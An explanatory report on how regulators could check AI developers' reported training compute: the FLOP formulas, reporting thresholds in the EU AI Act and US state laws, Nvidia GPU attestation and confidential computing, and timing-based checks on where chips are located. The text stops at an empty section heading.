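# Checking reported AI compute use with chip attestation, telemetry and location verification

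## What firms report about their compute, and what a check must show

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does. In artificial intelligence, it usually means the calculation used to build, or train, a model, which developers do on thousands of specialised chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, made for data centres). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at more than fourfold a year over the past decade. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so legislators who wanted a simple way to separate the most powerful models from ordinary ones have used compute thresholds. Some rules also require developers to report how much compute they used.

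Outsiders mostly have to trust what firms report about their compute. A developer knows how many chips it ran, for how long and how hard, but a regulator sees only the reported figure. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed checking such reports against evidence from the hardware: signed proof of a chip's identity, timing tests that limit where it can be, records of its activity, and measurements of its power draw. These proposals typically involve an operator, which runs the chips and reports on their use, and a verifier, an outside party such as a regulator or auditor that checks the report.

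Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPS" for either.

A language model consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the chips run tokens through the parameters to predict what comes next. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chips compare the prediction with the real text, calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust it slightly. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question, and needs only forward passes. The same chips can do both training and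 inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say it is difficult to tell large training runs from other AI work at the chip level, because both consist of basic arithmetic.

### Two ways to calculate a training total

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act describe two methods of estimating compute, one based on the model and the other on the hardware.

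The model method needs only a little arithmetic. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is where *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) gets its factor of two for a forward pass. A backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Two plus four makes six:

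C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the total training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In the Commission's example, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The formula leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once, so the Commission restricts it to models whose parameter count is well above a twelfth of that length in tokens. This restriction matters little for a large model on short texts but more for a small model on very long ones. The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for these P should be the number of active parameters. To apply the formula, an outsider therefore needs to know the architecture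 and the size of the training data, and developers often keep both secret.

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip and U the utilisation, the share of that peak that the job achieves. In the Commission's example, the developer of a language model published a figure of 370,000 chip-hours on the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

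How much rides on that assumption becomes clear with a larger run. Take 20,000 H100s working for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

20,000 × 8.64 million s × 989 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is the cluster's capacity, or what the chips could do if they never waited. In practice, they spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory, results from other chips, or someone to replace a broken part. The run would use about 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation and about 1.03 × 10²⁶ at 60%. American rules have set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, which this run crosses at about 58.5% utilisation. A verifier who knew the exact number of chips and the length of the run would still need to know the utilisation to tell whether the run crossed the threshold.

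The EU's main threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The same cluster passes it in about 15 days at 40% utilisation, and a run of this size would exceed it at any plausible utilisation.

The peak rate also depends on numerical precision. The figure of 989 trillion operations per second applies to 16-bit numbers, and an H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. The Commission tells providers to count all operations equally whatever the precision, so moving part of a run to 8-bit arithmetic raises the maximum number of operations the same chips could have performed.

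### Operations in the model and operations on the chip

The two methods can also disagree when everyone is honest and every input is correct, because the model formula counts the operations training requires in principle, and the chips may execute more.

When chips perform more operations than a developer reports for a training run, the usual reason is recomputation. A forward pass generates intermediate results that the backward pass needs, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often have the chip discard some and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the hypothetical example of an operator that claims a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP while its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. That 50% excess is on the high side, because one complete extra forward pass would raise the total from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, an increase of a third.

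Engineers distinguish two kinds of utilisation. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the operations the model requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation counts all the operations the chip executes. Scher and Thiergart note that the hardware figure is easier to measure from outside, because the model figure depends on the number of tokens processed and so requires more access to the job. The Commission's guidelines describe U simply as the average percentage of GPU utilisation, and elsewhere say that recomputation to save memory need not be counted.

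If the 60% in the earlier example of 20,000 chips is hardware utilisation, and it includes one full extra forward pass, a quarter of the executed operations are repeats. Model utilisation is then 45%, and the total drops from 1.03 × 10²⁶ to about 7.7 × 10²⁵. This puts the run below the 10²⁶ line instead of above it, without any misreporting.

The gap also makes verification harder, because physical measurements such as power draw reflect what the chips executed, while the declared figure may cover only what the model required. The difference could be recomputation or hidden work, which the operator runs but does not declare. Scher and Thiergart raise that possibility as a weakness in compute accounting, which tries to match all declared and checked work against everything the known chips could have done.

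### Who has to report, and to whom

The first US requirement for AI developers to report their compute came from *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. As Rahman and Tajdari summarise it, developers had to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and about their cybersecurity and risk-management practices. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and total computing power. The order did not provide for inspecting the chips behind these reports.

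The EU's AI Act is the most detailed of the rules in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. This period can begin before training does. Because developers allocate chips in advance, the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run begins, and to notify it if the estimate meets the threshold. The notification contains the figure, to two significant digits, and a description of how the provider arrived at it. Under the guidelines, the estimate should be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. Two significant digits therefore suggest more precision than the estimate needs to have, since the Commission's sample figure of 2.3 × 10²⁵ could stand for anything from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵.

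Below that threshold, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Some open-source models are exempt. The Commission's rough criterion for a general-purpose model is 10²³ FLOP plus the ability to generate language, images or video.

The guidelines also specify which operations count toward the cumulative total, partly by their purpose. If a developer has a model write 100 practice texts and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the texts are publicly accessible. The total excludes safety testing, failed experiments that taught only the staff something, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model then learns from (distillation). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of proposed mechanisms, cites Pistillo and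 Villalobos on the resulting gap, which is that a developer could train a parent above a threshold, never release it, and sell a distilled model that falls below. Chip measurements would not close such gaps, because the guidelines exclude these operations from the total.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses compute to define which models it covers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward). Developers above this threshold must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering items such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Those with revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments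 of catastrophic risk. The required items don't include a compute figure, and the statute doesn't mention recomputation. Each developer works out for itself whether it is above the threshold, and if it decides that it isn't, no document shows the calculation.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". This is a good requirement and suggests that the drafters saw the need for outside verification, but it does not yet provide a way to check what firms report.

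New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two laws require identical transparency reports, so New York doesn't require a compute figure either. The laws differ in how they are administered and enforced. In New York, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office, and penalties run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. The office might one day use its powers to ask for evidence about compute,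 but the Act does not require it to.

So of the four, only the AI Act gives an authority explicit powers to go behind a reported figure. The Commission can request information, evaluate models, demand corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and its enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. These are serious powers, but they work mainly on paper. A request for information brings in the provider's own records. An evaluation of the finished model shows what the model can do, and perhaps its size, but not how many operations went into it. None of the four prescribes evidence from the chips. (The US Chip Security Act does concern chips directly, but it is about where exported ones are and not about training totals.)

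### The claims inside one number

A reported training total combines several claims. O'Gara and colleagues treat the amount of compute, the type of work, the cluster's make-up and the chips' location as separate things to verify, each with its own technical requirements. Adding duration and completeness makes six things to verify. The last column of the table below uses simple arithmetic on the 20,000-chip run.

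| Claim | Where it enters the total | Effect if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips | N and H | 5,000 unlisted chips of the same type, equally busy, add a quarter |
| Where they are | Not in the formula, but it lets an inspector find them and avoid counting one twice | No direct effect on the total |
| For how long | L | A 125-day run reported as 100 days is a quarter larger than stated |
| What kind of work | The share of chip time that counts as training | Training reported as 20% of the work, when it was all of it, makes the true total five times larger |
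| How much work | U | 60% utilisation reported as 40% makes the true total half as large again |
| Nothing left out | Whether the sum has all its terms | No limit from the report itself |

The kind of work chips do deserves more attention than it tends to get, because misreporting it can produce a far bigger error than any realistic dispute over utilisation. The 20% in the table comes from a hypothetical case in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). A developer with its own data centre reports that 80% of its compute goes to inference and 20% to training, when the whole facility is working on one large training run. The report gives the correct location for every chip and accounts for every hour, but it understates training compute by a factor of five.

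A verifier can confirm the first five claims by examining the chips an operator has declared, but cannot confirm completeness that way, because examining declared chips cannot prove that there are no others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework around this split between declared and undeclared uses. For declared uses, a verifier checks whether the operator produced its models and outputs as it said, and whether the models, data and code have the required properties. For undeclared uses, the first task is to account for all the work in known data centres. The second is to establish that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could do the forbidden work. Evidence from chips helps with the first task. For the second, verifiers get no signed evidence from chips they don't know about, so the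 paper also looks to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem within a single site. If a verifier does not know which devices belonged to a training cluster and how they were connected, an operator can report accurately on some of the chips and omit the rest.

### Who might misreport

How much of this a verifier can learn without trusting the chips depends on who is reporting. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two cases.

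In the first case, a customer rents chips from a cloud provider and controls only the programs it runs on them. The provider controls the hardware, the operating system and the software that divides the machine among customers. It also knows which chips the customer rented and for how many hours, because it bills for them. That gives the verifier a second source for three of the four terms in the hardware formula. Most of the remaining doubt is about what the customer ran and how intensively it used the chips. A customer might also split one training run across several providers so that none of them sees a total above the threshold. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that such splitting is detectable, but add that this requires each provider to be able to recognise training on its own machines. The provider is also an operator, so the verifier can rely on its records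 only as far as it can trust the provider.

The second case is an operator that owns its machines and reports on its own work, like the developer in the 80% example. There is no separate owner to contradict its report, and it controls all the software, including any that collects readings from the chips. Rahman and Tajdari say that in this case their method of detecting training from such readings depends on two guarantees built into the hardware. The operator must be unable to switch off the readings or alter them at the source, and unable to insert invented ones into the channel that carries them to the verifier. Software alone cannot provide either guarantee, because the operator can change it.

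## How a chip proves its identity and its firmware

A verifier can trust a chip's readings only if it knows that they came from that chip and that the chip was running the maker's firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware). Remote attestation is the usual way to establish both. The chip sends a signed statement of its identity and the firmware it has loaded, and the verifier checks the signature against certificates from the maker. Nvidia has offered this on its data-centre chips since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It built the feature to let customers process private data on rented machines, not to check compute reports, which explains much of what the feature leaves out.

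Attestation relies on digital signatures and hashes. The owner of a private key uses it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a named party. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different number.

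### One attestation, step by step

Nvidia describes the process only in outline. Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and an H100, then comparing them with patents and a conference talk.

At the factory, Nvidia burns a different private key into fuses on each chip. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the machine around it. Nvidia certifies the matching public key. The private key and the chip's start-up code, which is stored in read-only memory, form the root of trust, which every later check relies on but none verifies.

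When the chip powers on, it begins a process called secure boot. The fixed code runs first, and it runs the next piece of firmware only if that piece has a valid Nvidia signature. Each piece then checks the one after it, through a series of small control processors inside the GPU. Some boards have a separate security chip that also checks the first piece. Once the firmware is loaded, hardware prevents any change to it until the chip resets, according to the Nvidia white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

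Secure boot keeps unsigned firmware off the chip, but it doesn't show an outsider which version is running, and an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature. So the chip also measures what it loads, meaning it hashes the firmware and important settings. The H100's report has 64 records for these measurements.

The chip then combines its fused secret with some of the firmware measurements to calculate a new pair of keys, called the attestation key. It signs reports with the private half and uses the fused key to sign a certificate for the public half. If the firmware behind those measurements changes, the chip calculates a different attestation key, and the old key's certificate doesn't cover the new firmware.

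The verifier picks a large random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip, which includes it in the signed report. The nonce shows that the report is fresh. Without it, someone could reuse a good report from January in June.

To identify whose signature it has, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates. The first two are for the attestation key and the fused key, the next two are for Nvidia's chip-provisioning system and the chip model, and the last is Nvidia's self-signed root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised machine might supply a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

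Finally, the verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct hashes for those versions (a reference integrity manifest), and compares them with the hashes in the report. The chip fails if any hash doesn't match. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same steps for a chip from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

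A pass means that a genuine, unrevoked chip answered the verifier's challenge and that its firmware matched Nvidia's list. A failure is harder to interpret, because a genuine, working chip can also fail. On some Hopper chips, Nvidia repairs faulty memory by permanently switching off part of it. Nvidia warns that this changes the chip's measurements and can make attestation fail with certain driver versions. A verifier checking thousands of chips would need a way to separate these failures from suspicious ones.

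Nvidia's attestation also doesn't directly check the driver, the program on the host computer that operates the GPU, even though one of Nvidia's lists of correct hashes is labelled "driver". In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver component. The reply explains that the chip instead measures its own firmware, including the firmware that the driver loads onto it.

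Software normally reads a chip's activity through the driver, so a verifier has to check the driver separately, for example through CPU attestation, before relying on those readings to verify a compute report.

### What the result contains

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything that can appear in the result of a check. The current version has 31 entries per chip. Some describe the chip, but most concern the check itself, such as whether the signatures were valid and whether the verifier fetched the reference lists.

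| What a verifier might want to know | What the result contains |
|---|---|
| Which chip it is | Hardware model and a unique identifier |
| Whether it is genuine | Status of the certificates and of the report's signature |
| What firmware it runs | Version numbers, and whether the measurements match Nvidia's list |
| How it is set up | Whether secure boot and debugging are on, and optionally its links to the switches that connect GPUs |
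| Whether the answer is fresh | Whether the nonce matches |
| Where it is | Nothing |
| How many hours it has worked | Nothing |
| How many operations it has done | Nothing |

According to Gu and colleagues, the chip's own report consists of hashes and version information, so reading it directly wouldn't fill the last three rows.

In the hardware formula, attestation provides evidence for N, the number of chips, and H, their peak rate. Suppose an operator declares 20,000 H100s and the verifier receives valid reports with 20,000 different identifiers. The operator then has access to at least that many genuine chips, and their peak rate follows from the chip model. The operator may have more, because the verifier receives no reports from chips the operator leaves out. The verifier must also still rely on the operator's word for L, the duration, and U, the utilisation, because a chip can produce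 an equally good report whether it spent the last 100 days training an AI model or sitting idle.

Designers of verification schemes would add evidence that attestation doesn't provide, for instance by timing a chip's replies to limit how far away it can be, or by having firmware keep signed records of use. These methods would still need attestation to show which chip replied and which firmware kept the records.

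### Joining the GPU to a CPU

A CPU prepares the GPU's data, sends it over and starts each piece of work, so proof about the GPU alone doesn't cover the CPU program that directs it. Confidential computing extends the proof to that program and runs the job inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) on both the CPU and the GPU. The machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter these environments.

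On the CPU, the TEE is a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. Normally the server's controlling software can read everything inside a virtual machine. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two technologies that Nvidia supports, isolate the virtual machine, encrypt its memory and produce a separate signed report on it.

The GPU can't read that encrypted memory, so the driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware inside the GPU agree on secret keys. The driver encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area of ordinary memory, called a bounce buffer. The GPU then copies the data from the buffer and decrypts it. The server's owner can read the buffer but sees only encrypted data. The GPU also blocks outside access to its protected memory and to most of its control registers, which hold its settings and status.

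Gu and colleagues tested this block by reading all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in an H100's register space. With confidential computing on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia doesn't publish what most of the registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether those 1,042 matter. They also found that some information about the order and completion of tasks passed through shared memory unprotected. A hostile server owner could use it to infer what the GPU was doing, and in some cases to interfere. The researchers reported the findings to Nvidia.

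If the CPU's report matches a software image that both sides have agreed on, and that software has attested the GPU, the verifier has good reason to think the agreed program is directing the GPU. The program could then keep its own count of training steps. But the verifier has to insist on a particular image. It learns very little about a chip's work from knowing only that the chip is in confidential mode, because that mode protects an undeclared training run just as well as an approved one.

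Confidential mode also hides some of the evidence that a verifier would want. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables the chip's performance counters in this mode, because someone could use them to infer what a customer's job is doing, and limits remote management to basic information about the card's health. A verifier could otherwise use those counters to estimate utilisation. A developer mode leaves them available, but it is meant for tuning software, not production work. Nvidia designed confidential mode to keep a customer's work private from whoever runs the server, and the same protections limit what a verifier can see.

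Checking identity and firmware doesn't require confidential mode, at least with current software. A forum answer in *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* described attestation as "effectively just Hopper" at the time. Nvidia now also lists a general form of GPU attestation that works without confidential computing. A regulator that only wanted to confirm an inventory could use this form without changing the operator's jobs.

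### Encryption on Hopper and Blackwell

The two generations differ mainly in how they protect data traveling between GPUs. Large models don't fit on one chip, so GPUs in a server constantly exchange results over NVLink, Nvidia's fast GPU connection.

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Memory beside the GPU's processor | Not encrypted, but closed to outside access | Same |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Same, or encrypted directly if the CPU supports it |
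| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | One, or all eight in certain servers | Up to eight |

Sources disagree about the first row. In a company blog post, Tinfoil (2026) says the GPU's memory stays unencrypted, and Gu and colleagues likewise say that code and data must be readable there while the GPU works on them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list GPU memory among the places where data stays encrypted. Their paper measures speed and assumes the security works, so the other two sources are probably more reliable on this point. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, and Nvidia protects it by blocking access.

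Hopper's unencrypted NVLink is a bigger weakness for verification, because an operator has physical access to the links. On Blackwell, dedicated hardware encrypts this traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on Nvidia's forum. In the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system, the protected area covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

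### What it costs in speed

Nvidia tested its HGX B300 server, from the Blackwell Ultra generation, with confidential computing on and off. The server ran Qwen 3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time. Nvidia varied the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 256 and used inputs of 1,024 and 8,192 tokens. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%. Nvidia advertises the result as up to 98% of normal performance, which is fair for the better cases, but the average loss across its 14 settings is nearly 4%.

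Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran a similar comparison on a server with eight B200s and Intel processors, changing only the confidential settings between paired runs. A mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. They also report losses of 30 to 40% with unadapted standard software.

Confidential mode contributes to that larger loss in two ways. It makes the software wait for each step's tokens to be copied back from the GPU before scheduling the next step, and it encrypts the channel through which the CPU sends the GPU instructions. Submitting one piece of work took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, and generating a single token can involve well over a hundred submissions. Software can avoid nearly all the extra submission time by recording the whole sequence once and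 submitting it as a unit. In a synthetic test, this cut the time per step from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times normal.

Training slows down more. In Asad and Grunseid's tests with eight GPUs, it ran 10 to 13% slower, and they attribute the whole loss to encrypting the traffic between GPUs. If the same loss applied to the 100-day run in the earlier example, the run would take more than 110 days. But that run uses 20,000 chips in thousands of servers, and the tests didn't measure traffic between servers, which Asad and Grunseid expect to be structurally harder to handle in confidential mode. A developer therefore can't use these tests to estimate how much its largest training job would slow down in this mode.

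### Which chips can do it

Nvidia's release notes for its confidential computing software cover the H100, H200 and B200, as well as the H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export rules. So a good part of the Nvidia hardware in China could in principle run in confidential computing mode.

Nvidia's certificates cover only Nvidia's chips. AMD supplies the CPU half of many Nvidia systems through SEV-SNP, and VentureBeat presents AMD's AI hardware as an alternative to Nvidia's encrypted racks. Gu and colleagues also cite research designs for confidential computing on other kinds of AI processor. It is much less clear what an outside verifier could check on TPUs, Google's in-house AI chips, or on Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend line. A verifier would need an equivalent of Nvidia's whole system from each maker, including the fused keys, certificates and lists of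 correct hashes. For chips without one, the inventory would again depend on paper records and inspection.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of installed AI chips that run in confidential mode. The closest is a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research firm IDC, in which 75% of organisations said they were adopting confidential computing. That counts organisations at any stage of adoption, including those that use it only on CPUs, so it doesn't show how many GPUs are involved. Most large training clusters probably leave confidential mode off, because it slows training and disables useful tools.

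### What the verifier has to trust

Nvidia takes part at almost every stage. It installs the keys, signs the firmware, and runs one online service that verifies reports, another that supplies the correct hashes, and a third that identifies certificates Nvidia has revoked. A verifier can run the comparison on its own computer, but it still needs the hash and revocation services. Intel, a rival chipmaker, also relies on Nvidia when it offers a combined check of Intel CPUs and Nvidia GPUs. It forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's verifier, and if that verifier is down, Intel issues no result at all.

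Several verifiers could easily reduce some of this dependence by keeping their own copies of the correct hashes and comparing them. Anyone can download the hashes, according to a wiki of the IETF, the internet standards body. But the job of issuing keys can't be shared in this way. A company that can certify a genuine chip can also certify a false one, by mistake or under government pressure. Nvidia also sells to the operators whose chips it would be vouching for. A US regulator might accept that arrangement, but a government that already fears backdoors in American chips probably wouldn't.

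A matching hash proves that the chip runs the firmware Nvidia released. Nvidia keeps most of that firmware closed, so the verifier has to trust that it measures and reports correctly. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish for certain which processor inside the H100 produces the attestation report, because a talk from the company pointed to one and its patents to another. They argue that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, but it shows how little of the design outsiders can examine. The lists of correct hashes also reveal little, because they identify many of the measured items only by number.

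An independent laboratory could review the source code under a confidentiality agreement and confirm that it compiles to firmware with the published hashes. This would help compute verification more than further checks on the certificates, because the largest unknown is what the firmware does.

### When the operator has the machine in hand

Nvidia says its design is meant to resist software attacks and basic physical ones, such as a device that listens on the connection between CPU and GPU, but not "sophisticated physical attacks" (Nertney and Mandakolathur). This limit is reasonable for a cloud customer, whose main worry is a curious administrator or another tenant. A large cloud company has little reason to take its own chips apart.

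The party being verified owns the building where the chips are kept, so it can work on one for months without anyone noticing. A government or large company can also pay for specialist equipment. However, Gu and colleagues argue that modern GPU packages are dense and layered, which makes opening one difficult and likely to destroy it. This is an obstacle, but it protects a large operator's chips less than a single user's, because an operator with 20,000 chips can afford to ruin some.

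Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken CPU TEEs from both Intel and AMD, and other attacks needed only software. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on security flaws in AMD's technology and four on flaws in Intel's, and note that the makers have to issue timely updates to fix them. Updates help most with flaws in firmware and software, and less with flaws in the physical design, which the maker can often change only in the next generation of chips.

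The effect on a signed report depends on what the attacker obtained. A signature proves that someone used the key, and the verifier infers that the chip did. If the attacker has extracted the key from the chip, that inference is no longer reliable. A report signed with the extracted key can pass every check, with genuine certificates, a matching nonce and correct hashes, and still describe a machine that doesn't exist or firmware that isn't running.

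If an attacker breaks the CPU's TEE, the GPU can still prove its identity and firmware, because the break does not by itself reveal the key fused into the GPU. But the verifier no longer knows which program is directing the GPU, so it cannot rely on any count of operations that program keeps. A simple inventory of chips would therefore remain more reliable after such a break than a scheme that uses confidential computing to report the work done.

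### Ways to make tampering harder to hide

One defense is to put the hardware in a tamper-evident enclosure, a case that shows visible damage or erases its keys when someone opens it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a secure enclosure around both the AI chip and a second processor that monitors it. An enclosure slows an attacker and leaves traces of tampering, but someone has to check for them, and technicians need to reach broken parts without setting off an alarm each time. Fitting enclosures to chips already in use would also require visiting every server.

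Nvidia can also revoke a key. Its service marks the certificate as revoked, and later checks on that chip fail. Because every chip has its own key, the loss of one needn't affect the others. But Nvidia can revoke a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft, and an operator that has extracted a key for its own use has no reason to report it. If researchers found a weakness common to a whole model, Nvidia would have to choose between revoking the keys of all those chips, which would leave honest owners unable to prove anything, and accepting reports that might be false.

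Inspection partly addresses both difficulties, and it doesn't have to cover every chip. If an operator had altered 1% of its 20,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. Detecting the alteration this way assumes that the inspectors choose the sample, that the operator can't swap chips beforehand, and that an altered chip looks different from an untouched one. The last assumption is doubtful because a careful attacker would try to leave the chip looking normal.

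Hardware fingerprints could help prove a chip's identity, because small physical differences from manufacturing can distinguish each chip from every other. An inspector would measure a chip when it is known to be genuine and compare later measurements with the first. A stolen key wouldn't be enough to pass this test, because the thief would also need the chip itself. Researchers have shown fingerprints of this kind on Nvidia's H200. Their usefulness for verification also depends on the test's error rate and on how stable the fingerprints remain after years of heat and wear. If the test wrongly rejected one genuine chip in a thousand, checking 20,000 genuine chips would produce about 20 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each by hand. A fingerprint also identifies only the chip, so the verifier would still need attestation to learn what firmware it runs.

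## How a chip's location is checked

A verifier needs to know where chips are so that it can inspect them and avoid counting any twice. The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China and some other countries, however, and most research on checking a chip's location aims to help officials detect chips smuggled past those restrictions. The resulting methods are therefore better at showing which country a chip is in than which building.

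### Why satellite positioning is unsuitable

A GPS receiver works out its position to within a few metres by comparing signals from several satellites. Inside a data centre, the walls often block these signals, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The party being checked would also control the receiver, and civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and easy to imitate. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) cites researchers who imitated them for about $200. In another demonstration, a University of Texas team steered a yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong.

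Some satellite signals are harder to fake. The US military encrypts its own, and Europe's Galileo system offers a civilian signal that receivers can authenticate. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a later implementation plan with the same title as the IAPS study, suggests using the Galileo signal as an extra check at data centres near borders, where owners would have to install antennas. This may not be enough, because someone could record a genuine signal and replay it elsewhere.

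Locating a machine by its internet address, or by nearby mobile masts and wifi networks, has similar problems. IAPS thinks such methods may be good enough for a company that has a lot to lose from being caught, but not for anyone with a strong reason to cheat. In those cases it prefers to time the chip's replies, which is much less precise, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, but harder to fake.

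### Timing a reply

A landmark server is an ordinary computer at a known place. As in attestation, it sends the chip a nonce, an unpredictable number that the chip signs and returns, but it also times the exchange on its own clock. No signal travels faster than light, so the elapsed time limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ v × (T − p) / 2

Here d is the distance between the landmark and the chip, v is the speed of the signal, T is the time from sending the number to receiving the answer, and p is the time the chip spends processing and signing. Dividing by two accounts for the return trip. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If T − p is 6 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of the landmark.

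Each millisecond of error in p changes the distance limit by 100 km. If the verifier subtracts 2 milliseconds for signing and the chip needs only 1, the limit is 100 km too low, and the chip could be outside the circle that is supposed to contain it. It is safer to subtract only the shortest time the chip could need, or nothing at all, and accept a larger circle.

IAPS gives an example based on real network measurements. A message between a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka. IAPS concludes that the chip is very unlikely to be in China. If the owner resells the chip and it ends up in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 km. A circle of that radius around Osaka contains Japan and most of China, so the regulator can no longer rule out China and has a reason to investigate.

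The example assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio and laser links can be faster, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second. At that speed, the distance limit for the Tokyo chip rises to about 1,400 km. Shanghai is roughly 1,370 km from Osaka, so an honest owner in Tokyo could no longer show that its chip wasn't in Shanghai. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS estimated that the stricter rule might fail to clear chips whose locations were reported honestly more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would largely solve the problem in this case, but a global system would need many more landmarks.

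An operator can delay a reply by holding it back or sending it on a detour. This increases T and enlarges the circle, so the chip may seem farther from the landmark but never nearer. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a fast reply shows that the chip is close, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. A verifier should therefore test whether a chip is near its declared site, not whether it is far from a forbidden one. It can set a maximum reply time for each site and investigate chips that repeatedly exceed it.

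### Combining several landmarks

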